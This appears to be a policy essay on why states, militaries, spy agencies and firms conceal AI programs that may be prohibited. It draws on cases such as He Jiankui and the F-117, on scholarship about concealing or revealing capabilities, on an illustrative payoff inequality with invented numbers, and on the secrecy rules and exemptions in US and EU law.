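# AI programs that governments, militaries, spy agencies and firms have reason to conceal

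## What counts as a prohibited use, and why some actors keep quiet

Governments, militaries, intelligence agencies and companies run AI programs that they do not describe in public. Much of this work is probably mundane, but some of it may involve uses that are illegal or that many scientists and states want to ban, such as weapons that select human targets on their own. How outsiders learn of a prohibited use depends partly on whether the people responsible want it known.

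The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui worked in secret for about two years to alter human embryos with the editing tool CRISPR, and in October 2018 a volunteer gave birth to twin girls, the first gene-edited babies. His team meant to stay silent until a leading medical journal published the result. *CRISPR's China Crisis*, an article in the biotechnology trade magazine GEN, reports that He Jiankui had already given exclusive interviews to an Associated Press reporter to secure the widest possible coverage upon publication.

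A journal's registration rule led to the exposure of He Jiankui's secret trial. *Nature* requires authors to enter any human trial in a public registry before they submit a manuscript, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019). On November 8, 2018, He Jiankui therefore posted a belated description of the trial, with key genetic data on the twins, to a Chinese registry. A reporter for the same magazine found the entry and broke the story on November 25. The Associated Press published its own story within hours, and He Jiankui then claimed the births in a series of YouTube videos, according to Scientific American (2018). Thirteen months later, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, according to a CBS News story listed by the Science History Institute.

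Contrary to the usual account, He Jiankui announced the gene-edited babies only after a registry entry had exposed him. He had made the entry only because he wanted a paper in *Nature*, so this is still a clear case of publicity-driven exposure, meaning discovery that happens because someone wanted attention, credit, customers or deterrent effect. The exposure lag, meaning the time between the start of a hidden program and its public discovery, was about two years.

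Suppose an air force unit has trained a system to find and strike people without an operator's approval. Its engineers don't have to meet a journal's requirements or publish before a rival laboratory, and their ordinary work doesn't require them to enter the project in a public register. The unit is a concealing actor, an organization that expects to lose more than it gains if its AI work becomes known, and it may never reach the point at which He Jiankui was caught.

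### Who has something to lose

Classified defense programs are military projects whose details people with access cannot legally disclose. Their managers fear that rivals will adapt. For example, a method of steering drones through jamming loses much of its value once the enemy works out how it functions. Military planners would call such a method a clandestine capability.

Intelligence agencies share that worry, since a target who learns of a surveillance method can change phones. They also face legal and political risks at home that missile programs mostly don't, because judges can halt a collection program and voters can punish the government that approved it.

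States under sanctions or embargo, such as Russia, Iran and North Korea, already face some of the penalties that exposure would bring, but they still fear additional sanctions and the loss of the middlemen who still sell to them. Companies that sell a banned product risk fines, and those that depend on foreign hardware risk losing it under export controls, the rules that forbid the sale of goods such as advanced AI chips to certain countries or buyers, or require a license for it.

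The groups overlap. A contractor that builds a targeting system is a firm inside a classified program, and an embargoed state's army may well run its most sensitive AI work. The fears listed here are inferences from each group's position. They explain why an organization would hide something, but they are not evidence that it is doing anything forbidden.

### Red lines and prohibited uses

A red line is a rule that nobody may pursue a given AI capability or use, whatever the benefit. Much of the phrase's popularity comes from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. They asked governments to agree internationally on red lines by the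 end of 2026.

The organizers separate limits on uses (what people may do with a system) from limits on behaviors (what a system may be able to do), and they decline to endorse any particular red line. The items on their published list are examples that diplomats and scientists would still have to define, not settled law, though they may be cited that way.

Governments will almost certainly miss the date. In September 2026 President Trump rejected international control of AI in his speech to the UN General Assembly, calling it a "globalist scheme" (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Two months later UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within the next year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026), and such a framework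 would be looser than a list of bans.

"Prohibited use" is the wider term. It covers any use of AI that a law, treaty, official policy or contract bars, or that a widely backed proposal would bar. These differ greatly in force. Someone who breaks a law may face a fine or prison, while officials can change a policy they wrote, and a proposal binds nobody. A contract binds only its parties. Early in 2026, for instance, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to remove limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. Those limits did not cover the department's use of other suppliers' models.

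### Six uses and the rules that cover them

Six uses recur in the proposals. For several of them, the description of existing rules below relies largely on the *Global Call*, whose organizers have an interest in showing that their demands have precedent.

- Weapons that choose human targets on their own. No treaty deals with them specifically. The general law of war binds every party to a conflict. The Pentagon also has an internal directive, number 3000.09, that demands senior review of certain autonomous weapons, and it reaches suppliers only through procurement terms, as the compliance vendor behind Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI* notes.

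- AI control of nuclear launch. In 2024 the American and Chinese heads of state agreed that humans, and never AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. This is a political statement. No court can enforce it, and it leaves the other nuclear-armed states where they were.

- Mass surveillance and social scoring, which means rating people on their conduct and treating them accordingly. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency, adopted a recommendation in 2021 that calls for a ban on both. Recommendations create no legal duty. EU law does ban social scoring, and it restricts live facial recognition, but its AI rules contain no general prohibition of mass surveillance.

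- Large-scale cyberattack. Most countries punish private hackers under ordinary criminal law, which does little to restrain a state's own hackers working abroad. Rules specific to AI are mostly voluntary. OpenAI, for example, has undertaken to halt development of a model above a critical level of offensive skill until it has specified adequate safeguards.

- Help with biological or chemical weapons. This is the firmest ban of the six. The Biological Weapons Convention (1975) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) bind their member states whatever tools the weapon makers use, so a member that builds such a weapon with an AI model's help is as much in breach as one that does it by hand.

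- Covert manipulation of people's choices. EU law bans some forms of it. Elsewhere the ban is largely a proposal.

The chemical weapons treaty is the only one of these instruments with a serious inspection system. Inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all, but a government that wanted to keep a stockpile would not have declared it. A future AI treaty that relied on declarations would have the same gap, and a training run or a piece of targeting software is much easier to hide than a warehouse of nerve agent.

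### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

Most recently, on November 21, 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapon systems by 2028. They did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), so headlines about a decision to draft rules are accurate but incomplete.

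An expert group had done the preparatory work under a mandate from 2023, and it adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to its chair in a United Nations transcript. The group had also provisionally agreed on a description of the weapons to be regulated. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. This is close to the ordinary meaning of an autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets with no further action by an operator.

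Opposition to legally binding rules, rather than disagreement over definitions, held up the talks in November. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted such rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed immediate negotiations on a rulebook but failed to get them. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

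A state that fields an autonomous weapon before 2028 breaks no treaty written specifically for such weapons, though it may still violate the general law of war, depending on whom the weapon hits. Since there is no ban on autonomous weapons, the state cannot be hiding its program for fear of being caught breaking one, but it could be hiding it to keep rivals from adapting.

### The European list

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, is the closest thing to a law listing prohibited AI uses. It originally covered eight categories. INNOQ's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* lists among them social scoring, subliminal manipulation, live biometric surveillance, and police forecasts of crime based solely on a person's profile. Since December 2, 2026, the article has also banned systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable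 people without their consent and systems that produce child sexual abuse material, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Modulos warns that companies that offer or deploy a banned system could face legal challenges, so a firm would have reason to keep a product that might be banned from being noticed.

These bans are narrower than their short names suggest. The ban on manipulation, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, has three main conditions. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It must aim at, or result in, a material distortion of behavior, by impairing people's ability to make an informed decision so that they choose what they otherwise would not. And this must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. A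 covert campaign that shifted each of a million voters very slightly would be unlikely to meet the last two conditions, although it is the kind of campaign that the *Global Call* proposes to ban as manipulation of large populations.

The EU AI Act's bans took effect on February 2, 2025, and authorities could enforce them from August of that year. By February 2026, no authority had announced any enforcement action, and the power to bring one was spread across many national bodies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The lack of cases in that period is therefore weak evidence of how many breaches occurred.

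### Prohibited for whom?

The Act also does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever operates it. Suppose a police force and an intelligence agency in the same European city buy the same live facial recognition software. The police may break the law if they use it outside the narrow cases that the Act allows. If the agency uses it only for national security, the Act does not ban that use, even if the agency keeps it secret, though other laws may still constrain it.

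Much of what armed forces and spy agencies do with AI is lawful for them and secret by default. This secrecy is very weak evidence of a breach, because they would hide a program whether or not it was lawful. Silence is somewhat stronger evidence when a company advertises everything else it makes but says nothing about one product, though even then it may be protecting a trade secret.

He Jiankui's case raised a similar problem. Discover's *Chinese Scientist Claims He's Created World's First Gene-Edited Babies* noted at the time that China prohibited human cloning but did not specifically outlaw gene editing when the twins were born. Nearly every expert who commented thought the work was wrong, but it took an investigation to establish what he could be punished for. Chinese authorities later referred to a fake ethical review certificate, and a court sent him to prison.

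Hidden AI programs are seldom investigated. Sometimes there are documents, such as a contract or a court filing, but more often there is only an allegation from an official, a journalist or a campaigner. Activists allege, for example, that drones able to strike on their own have already been used in a few conflicts. Without documents or allegations, one can only argue from motive, but organizations that break no rules may also have a motive to hide their programs from enemies.

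A lawful use can still cross a red line, which the *Global Call* defines as a limit that holds under any circumstances, with no exception for soldiers or spies. For example, an army could comply with every rule that binds it in 2026 while using a weapon that chooses its own human targets, which around 100 governments want to prohibit.

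## How an actor decides to hide or reveal

Secrecy protects a weapon from countermeasures, but a weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on earth in response to any American nuclear attack, but the machine fails as a deterrent because the Soviets have told nobody about it. The real Soviet Union later made a similar mistake when it fielded its own version of the machine, Perimetr, and for some time did not disclose it.

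*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), by the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, opens with the Soviet doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, which would have worked just as well if Moscow had advertised it. The article focuses on clandestine capabilities, such as the cyber and electronic methods that the United States has allegedly developed to disable North Korean missiles before launch. If North Korean engineers learned which flaws those methods exploit, they could repair them. The United States could claim to have such a method without showing it, but its rivals would probably not believe the claim, and a demonstration that convinced them would also help them find the flaw.

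In 2016, Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, described the Pentagon's policy this way: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." That description doesn't specify which programs to reveal and which to conceal.

### Two conditions for showing a secret

In *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), Green and Long argue that a state in a long peacetime rivalry is more likely to reveal a clandestine capability when it has other ways of doing the same job, and when it doubts that its rival could counter the capability. Most earlier scholars thought that states had few incentives to reveal such capabilities at all.

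Long set out the reasoning in International Security's podcast episode *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). A state that has several ways of doing something can do without one of them. If a rival would need many years to fix the weakness that a capability exploits, the state can talk about the capability freely and keep most of its value during those years. A state will keep a method secret for as long as it can if the method has no substitute and a rival could defeat it with a quick software patch.

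Two Cold War cases illustrate the extremes of hiding and revealing. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare program called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so Washington gave no hint of the program. In 1983, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about how its forces had shot down a Korean airliner. The interception method was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defense bureaucracy was likely to resist an expensive overhaul of its communications. Green and Long offer this only as a possible explanation of the decision to publish, and such explanations are easy to construct once the outcome is known.

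The most detailed evidence in *Conceal or Reveal* concerns US tracking of Soviet submarines. In the 1960s the US Navy could track the submarines that carried Soviet nuclear missiles, which gave Washington a warning of war that it could not easily get elsewhere. American officials expected the Soviets to catch up quickly if they learned of the tracking, so they kept it secret. After John Walker, a spy inside the Navy, and his accomplices revealed it to the Soviets, Moscow built missiles with a much longer range and moved its submarines closer to home, where it could protect them.

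By the 1980s the Americans had recovered some of the lost ability, and this time admirals discussed it openly, including in testimony to Congress. They had concluded that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines no matter how much they knew. One former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb.

This fits the theory well, but it is only one rivalry, and its most important disclosure was a theft. Long says that he and Green never found a satisfactory way to include a state's ability to keep secrets in the theory. The Soviet response is also hard to attribute to Walker alone. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, says the Soviets retreated to home waters because of improving American methods and longer-range missiles, which let Moscow act on an old preference for defense.

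By the same reasoning, an army would hide an AI tool that depends on a flaw in enemy software, but it could reveal one of several types of drone without losing much. Militaries may keep AI tools secret more often than they did submarines, because software is usually faster to change than a fleet.

### When others copy the weapon

A rival may also copy what it sees. David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised the risk that technology spreads in a reply to Green and Long, which *International Security* printed with Green and Long's answer as *Correspondence* (2020). Neither of Green and Long's two conditions measures this risk directly. One concerns the alternatives available to the state that reveals, and the other the rival's ability to defend itself. A state could have many substitutes for a weapon and face a rival with no defense against it, yet still regret teaching that rival or some third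 country to build one. Long said on the podcast a year later that he and Green considered the two conditions only a start.

The United States developed the B-1 bomber in the open, and its design influenced the Soviet Tu-160, which looks rather like it. This was a mild case of copying. Copying would probably be a larger worry with AI, because a country that steals a trained model gets a working product, whereas one that steals a bomber's drawings still has to build a factory.

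### Stealth aircraft, half hidden

Thomas Mahnken, who heads a Washington defense think tank, treats the choice as a matter of timing in *Selective Disclosure* (2020). He distinguishes the date a program starts, the dates its owner unveils it, deploys it and uses it in combat, and the date an enemy learns in detail how it works. A government can reveal one aspect of a program long before the rest.

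The F-117, the first aircraft designed around stealth, became public piecemeal. In June 1975 the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Pentagon was paying companies to design a plane that could escape enemy radar. The Air Force launched the F-117 program in November 1978. In August 1980, during an election campaign, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States had a new technology that changed the military balance. The announcement shocked the program's managers. It helped deflect criticism of President Carter for canceling the B-1, though the F-117 would also soon need budgets too large to hide. The plane entered service in October 1983, but the Pentagon did not admit its existence until November 10, 1988, just after another election.

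The exposure lag was ten years from the program's launch, but readers of the trade press had known about the research since 1975. Outsiders may likewise learn that an army is studying autonomous drones long before they learn that it has used them, so it matters which discovery a lag refers to.

Secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15 percent to the cost of the B-2, a larger stealth bomber for which security officially ranked ahead of performance. It also kept weapons out of use. In 1986 the Air Force nearly sent the F-117 to bomb Libya, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was reluctant to expose it. Operators who can't train in the open may never learn to use a weapon well. In the 1860s the French army developed an early machine gun in such secrecy that it had little effect on the war with Prussia that followed.

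Despite the secrecy, an engineer at the contractor Hughes sold the Soviets information about the B-2 bomber's radar, which the FBI discovered in 1981. Members of Congress suspected that the Pentagon was using classification to avoid scrutiny, and in 1986 the Air Force responded by publishing the bomber's overall cost.

Mahnken proposes five criteria for disclosure. Two of them, how fast and how cheaply the rival can respond, are close to Green and Long's second condition. The other three are how much the rival fears the capability, how its bureaucracy is likely to react, and how soon the revealing state could field something better. A country with a strong successor in development loses less by showing the current model.

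An actor can reveal part of a program and hide the rest. Holmes recommends showing what a force can do while hiding the technical data. The United States seems to have done this with stealth in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets see that the technology was real but fed them false details about how it worked. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. Much of the public account of the deception comes from one of its chief architects, so its effect may be overstated.

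States also advertise things that don't work, so a government's boast about an AI weapon needs checking as much as its denial does. In an American missile-defense program of 1983 and 1984, test directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came near it, which would have made a near miss look like a hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for this to work. For the fourth test, the directors left out the explosives and illuminated the target so that the interceptor's sensors could find it more easily, and officials announced a success.

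### Revealing in a crisis

Green and Long think that revealing a capability during a crisis has limited use. The rival may back down, repair the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, are more optimistic. Their report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, uses a formal model of two states, an aggressor and a defender, that bargain under uncertainty about each other's strength. A state that reveals a weapon changes its opponent's estimate of who would win a war. The authors find that this makes sense in three situations:

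- One state is much stronger, and its opponent acts as if it weren't. The stronger state can show a new weapon as a substitute for direct military pressure, provided that the opponent notices and understands.

- The two are about equally strong, but one of them is gambling, perhaps because its leaders fear losing power at home. The other can show a hidden weapon to make the gamble look worse.

- A state has performed badly in some other war, and its rivals have lowered their opinion of it. New weapons can make up for the impression. On this ground the authors expected Russia to show off more new weapons than the United States in the following years, because of its losses in Ukraine.

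The last case doesn't require a crisis, and it seems the most useful for predicting who will boast. The other two require a government to know how its rival's leaders think, which Jensen and colleagues concede takes extensive intelligence. Mahnken agrees with Green and Long here because he thinks a new weapon is unlikely to override the politics that brought two states to the brink of war.

None of these studies measures how often states reveal rather than hide. Jensen and colleagues turned to a model partly because states conceal or exaggerate their power, which leaves the historical record uneven. Programs that stayed hidden are missing from that record, so the known cases overstate how often secrets come out.

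### Why silence proves little

In ordinary markets, a seller's silence can reveal that a product is poor. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed this in separate 1981 papers, and the result is now called "unraveling." Suppose that used cars are worth anything from 0 to 100, spread evenly, and that every seller can prove a car's value for free. If buyers paid the average of 50 for a car without proof, every seller with a better car would provide proof. Buyers would then realize that the remaining cars were worth 25 on average, so sellers with cars worth more than 25 would provide proof too. This continues until only the worst cars lack proof, and buyers correctly take silence as a sign of low value.

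The result depends on conditions that secret AI programs don't meet. If it did hold for them, a government that declined to describe its targeting software would in effect be admitting that the software broke the rules.

Fewer sellers prove what their cars are worth as proof becomes more expensive. If it costs 10 to prove a car's value, sellers with cars worth less than 20 will keep quiet, because proof would earn them less than it cost. If it costs 50, no seller offers proof, and buyers learn nothing from silence. For a military, the main drawback of offering proof is what enemies learn from it. *Dual Use Deception*, a study of arms control, makes this point about technologies built into many military systems, where a state that demonstrated its compliance could expose information about its other capabilities. AI software is probably a strong example, since inspectors who checked whether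 a targeting system left the decision to a human might also see which sensors fed it and how well they worked.

The audience also has to know there is something to ask about. Buyers can see that a car is for sale, but nobody expects a report on a program whose existence is secret. The seller has to be free to speak, too. An officer who could prove that a classified program was lawful would commit a crime by publishing the proof.

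Unraveling should work better among companies that sell to the public, because their customers can compare them. Even there, silence reveals more about a firm whose competitors all publish safety tests than about a firm in an industry where nobody publishes anything.

### A simple inequality

The considerations so far fit into one inequality. It is an illustration and does not come from Green and Long, Mahnken or the CSIS report. It takes the program as given and covers only the choice between announcing it and hiding it. Six quantities matter, five of them costs or gains in the same arbitrary unit:

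- B is the gain from publicity, such as deterrence, customers or prestige.
- k is the cost of keeping the secret, including security staff and lost training.
- q is the probability that outsiders discover the program anyway.
- r is the extra penalty for having hidden it.
- S is the penalty for the use itself, such as a fine, sanctions or lost votes.
- L is the loss when rivals adapt, or when authorities close the channel on which the program relies.

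An actor that reveals gets the publicity and takes both losses for certain, so its payoff is

B − S − L

An actor that hides pays k for certain. With probability q it also suffers S and L, plus r for the concealment, and it gets no benefit from publicity that it didn't arrange. Its expected payoff is

−k − q(S + L + r)

Revealing pays when B − S − L is greater than −k − q(S + L + r). Moving k and the q terms to the left, and S and L to the right, gives

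**B + k + q·r > (1 − q)(S + L)**

The left side of the inequality contains the benefits of revealing a program, which are publicity, no cost of secrecy, and no risk of punishment for a cover-up. The right side contains the losses an actor can expect to avoid by hiding it. The table applies the inequality to five cases, using invented numbers chosen to be plausible relative to one another.

| Case | B | k | q | r | S | L | Left side | Right side | Better choice |
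|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified targeting tool | 10 | 5 | 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 60 | 15.5 | 58.5 | Hide |
| Domestic surveillance program | 1 | 4 | 0.3 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 11 | 49 | Hide |
| Heavily sanctioned state's drone | 20 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 24 | 6.5 | Reveal |
| The same state's parts suppliers | 0 | 3 | 0.4 | 2 | 5 | 50 | 3.8 | 33 | Hide |
| Firm with illegally obtained chips | 5 | 5 | 0.3 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 16 | 56 | Hide |

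The targeting tool stays secret almost entirely because an enemy who understood it could hide from it. Its managers face little legal danger, which is consistent with the weak rules on military AI. The surveillance program would also be easier to evade if its targets understood it, and exposure would carry large legal and political risks at home. It gains almost nothing from publicity.

A state already under heavy sanctions loses little by boasting of its drone. Other countries have cut off most of the trade they are willing to cut off, so S is only 3. If a state with normal trade relations built the same drone and nothing else differed, S might be 50. The right side would then rise to 30, above the 24 on the left, and that state would do better to hide the drone.

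A sanctioned state is likely to display its drone publicly but hide where the chips inside it came from. Naming the trading company that smuggled them would bring the state no prestige and would lose it the supplier.

The firm's L is the loss of its supply route once officials find it. With these numbers, the firm would have to think exposure was more than 70 percent likely before confessing publicly became the better choice. The thresholds for the targeting tool and the surveillance program are almost the same, at 71 and 72 percent. Different invented numbers would move these thresholds, but the general pattern holds fairly well: when S and L are large compared with B and k, an actor stays silent even at a substantial risk of discovery.

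Punishing cover-ups does little to deter them when discovery is unlikely. If the penalty r for hiding the targeting tool rose from 5 to 50, the left side would rise by only 4.5, because q is 0.1. Heavier penalties for the use itself can give those who have already broken a ban more reason to hide it. Doubling the firm's S from 60 to 120, for example, raises the right side from 56 to 98. The same penalty may still deter other firms from buying illegal chips.

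Leniency can give a firm a reason to confess. Suppose regulators cut the penalty from 60 to 10 for firms that report themselves privately. Reporting would then cost the firm 30 (10 for the penalty and 20 for the lost supply route), while hiding would still cost it 35 on average, so the firm would do better to report.

### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality does not account for when a secret is exposed. An actor whose secret comes out after ten years has had ten years of use from it, so treating late exposure like immediate exposure makes hiding look worse than it is. The F-117's managers would surely have accepted an eventual unveiling in exchange for a decade's head start.

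The chance of exposure also changes. It falls with more spending on security and rises as more people become involved. New technology can raise or lower it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), Allison and Herzog describe an arms race between technologies that help states acquire nuclear weapons and technologies that improve detection. Estimating how often hidden programs leak requires separate evidence.

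The actor also weighs only its own payoffs, ignoring what other countries may gain or lose from a disclosure. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race to deploy a dangerous military technology and finds that learning about rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk of disaster.

The inequality treats a government as one person, which is probably its largest omission. Mahnken describes several groups inside a weapons program who want different things. Many research scientists favor open publication. Procurement officials want to show results to protect next year's budget. Security officers are there to keep secrets, while commanders want surprise in wartime but also need to train their troops. Only the most senior leaders can weigh all of this, and they may have motives of their own, as the timing of the stealth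 announcements in 1980 and 1988 suggests.

An office may also hide a program from its own government. The people who fund and oversee the office can't easily see what it does, which economists call a principal–agent problem. *Secret Innovation* (2024) applies this idea to two secret American projects of the early Cold War, the CIA's mind-control research and the first reconnaissance satellites. Revealing a program could anger the office's superiors, so the office could have reason to hide one that its government would happily announce.

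Companies that work for governments face similar pressures to reveal and to conceal. E. J. Herold, a former NATO official who had also worked for IBM, said on the International Security podcast that firms want to promote what they make in order to profit, but most value the client's trust more. Herold thought that technology companies are less inclined to secrecy than the rest of the defense industry because their business depends on open standards, but that they quickly learn to keep secrets once they have government clients.

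Individuals have the most lopsided payoffs. An engineer who reveals a secret project may get all the fame while the employer bears nearly all of L, so the engineer may want to speak when the organization clearly shouldn't. Criminal penalties for leaking exist partly to correct this by giving the individual a large S. He Jiankui had no such conflict because he both ran the project and stood to gain the fame, and nobody above him had a secret to protect.

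## How law and contracts keep programs out of view

A government that wants to hide an AI program has an advantage over a smuggler because it writes the secrecy rules. In the inequality above, those rules lower q, the chance that outsiders find out, and spread k, the cost of keeping quiet, over a security system that exists anyway. The rules protect lawful and unlawful programs equally well.

### How a lawful program disappears

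A hypothetical American AI tool that picks out mobile missile launchers in satellite images would break no law, but the public would still be unlikely to hear of it.

The U.S. government can conceal an AI program by classifying information about it. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, a designated official decides whether disclosure could damage national security, and how badly. The official marks the information "Confidential" if disclosure could cause damage, "Secret" if the damage could be serious and "Top Secret" if it could be exceptionally grave. The official also writes a guide, and anyone who later mentions the program in a document copies the guide's marking, so one decision can cover thousands of pages. The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal a violation of law or prevent embarrassment, but most people in a position to notice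 such an abuse work inside the program.

In a notice to industry, the US Air Force mentioned frequent over-classification, high error rates, a backlog of about 140 million paper pages and hundreds of officials with the power to classify information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). In October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial, to begin within six months, of an AI system that would manage classification and might eventually hold the authoritative record of every original classification decision. The system could release harmless material sooner, but Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that it could repeat a mistake faster than people do. He also warned that an adversary could assemble a secret from many harmless fragments, which is one reason agencies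 withhold facts that look trivial.

To get access to the launcher tool, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know," meaning that the job requires the information. For its most sensitive projects, called special access programs, the Pentagon keeps lists of the people it has admitted. Some of these programs are unacknowledged, which means that officials are not allowed to confirm that they exist. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who sits next to someone using the tool might never hear of it, and neither might a lawyer who would have objected to it.

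The US government publishes its total intelligence spending each year but very little detail. The Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949 lets the CIA receive money that Congress voted to other departments. When a taxpayer sued to see the agency's accounts, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Richardson* (1974) that he had no standing. The size of big projects used to expose them, as it threatened to do with the F-117. But an AI tool adapted from a commercial model might cost only a few million dollars, an amount that fits within a general budget line for software.

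Federal agencies normally announce large contracts, but procurement rules make an exception when a notice would reveal classified information. A journalist can request the contract under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency may black out properly classified information and the supplier's trade secrets, or refuse to confirm or deny that the contract exists.

Congress oversees secret programs in closed session. For some special access programs, the law lets the defense secretary waive the usual report and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee. Members who learn something alarming can't simply announce it. On June 3, 2026, Senator Ron Wyden (2026), a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to colleagues that the court supervising foreign intelligence surveillance had issued an opinion in March describing serious abuses of Section 702.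 This law lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a warrant for each target. The committee's chairman and vice chairman, from opposite parties, had asked the administration to publish the opinion by May 15, and it had refused. Wyden could only leave a classified letter in the Senate's security office and urge senators to read it there before they voted on the law.

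The committees may not know everything either. In April 2021 Wyden and Senator Martin Heinrich wrote to intelligence chiefs about a CIA data collection that included information on Americans, and alleged that the agency had long hidden details from Congress and the public. Merchant, who covered the story for the Associated Press, noted that large parts of the declassified letter were still blacked out. Readers could learn little about why the senators were worried.

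### Exemptions in AI law

The EU AI Act's exemption for military and intelligence work, mentioned earlier, is in Article 2(3), which has three parts:

- The Act leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, whatever kind of organization a state entrusts with the work.
- It does not apply to AI systems insofar as someone sells or uses them exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.
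- It does not apply to systems that nobody has put on the EU market if people in the EU use the output exclusively for those purposes.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. According to the Act's preamble, a system that a company built for an army comes under the Act once somebody uses it, even temporarily, for policing or humanitarian work.

A supermarket that used cameras to infer its cashiers' emotions would break Article 5 of the EU AI Act, unless it had a medical or safety reason, and could face a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An army could use the same cameras on its sentries without breaking the Act, which exempts purely military systems. Companies that sell high-risk systems in Europe have to keep technical documentation, report serious incidents and, in most cases, register the system in an EU database, but none of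 this applies to a purely military product. For anyone trying to find hidden programs, the missing records probably matter more than the missing ban, because outsiders notice things through records, such as He Jiankui's registry entry.

The exemption does not free a government from all other law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a state ordering telecom companies to keep or hand over telephone and internet records could not escape EU privacy rules merely by invoking national security. The European Convention on Human Rights also still binds intelligence agencies.

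The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened its AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3(2), a state need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the state's democratic institutions. Critics can cite this condition, but the treaty has no court to rule on whether a state has met it. Article 3(4) excludes matters of national defense unconditionally.

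American state laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, regulate developers rather than armies, but California's SB 53 still has something close to a military exemption. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect national security, trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. They must describe the kind of redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can therefore usually tell that something has been removed, unlike with a classified program.

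### NSM-25 and NSPM-11

Most US government rules on national security AI are presidential policy, which the next president can replace. President Biden set them out in NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024). Its public companion, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (White House, 2024), listed uses that agencies could not pursue.

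Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer a person's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. They also could not remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Axios' *White House lays out AI national security guidance* (2024) gave the suppression of free speech as its example of a prohibited use. FedScoop mentioned another restriction, on estimating casualties before a strike, which agencies could still do with AI if they had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw it.

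A second list covered "high-impact" uses, such as labeling someone a suspected terrorist. These were legal but required a risk assessment, testing, human oversight and ongoing monitoring, though officials could waive these safeguards.

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on June 5, 2026. It rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance, a little over nineteen months after Biden signed NSM-25.

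| | NSM-25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Public list | General bar on censorship, ideological bias and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| High-risk uses | Public list, with minimum safeguards | Left to a later governance policy |
| Publication | Required for the framework, and for agency guidance where feasible | Not required for the governance policy |
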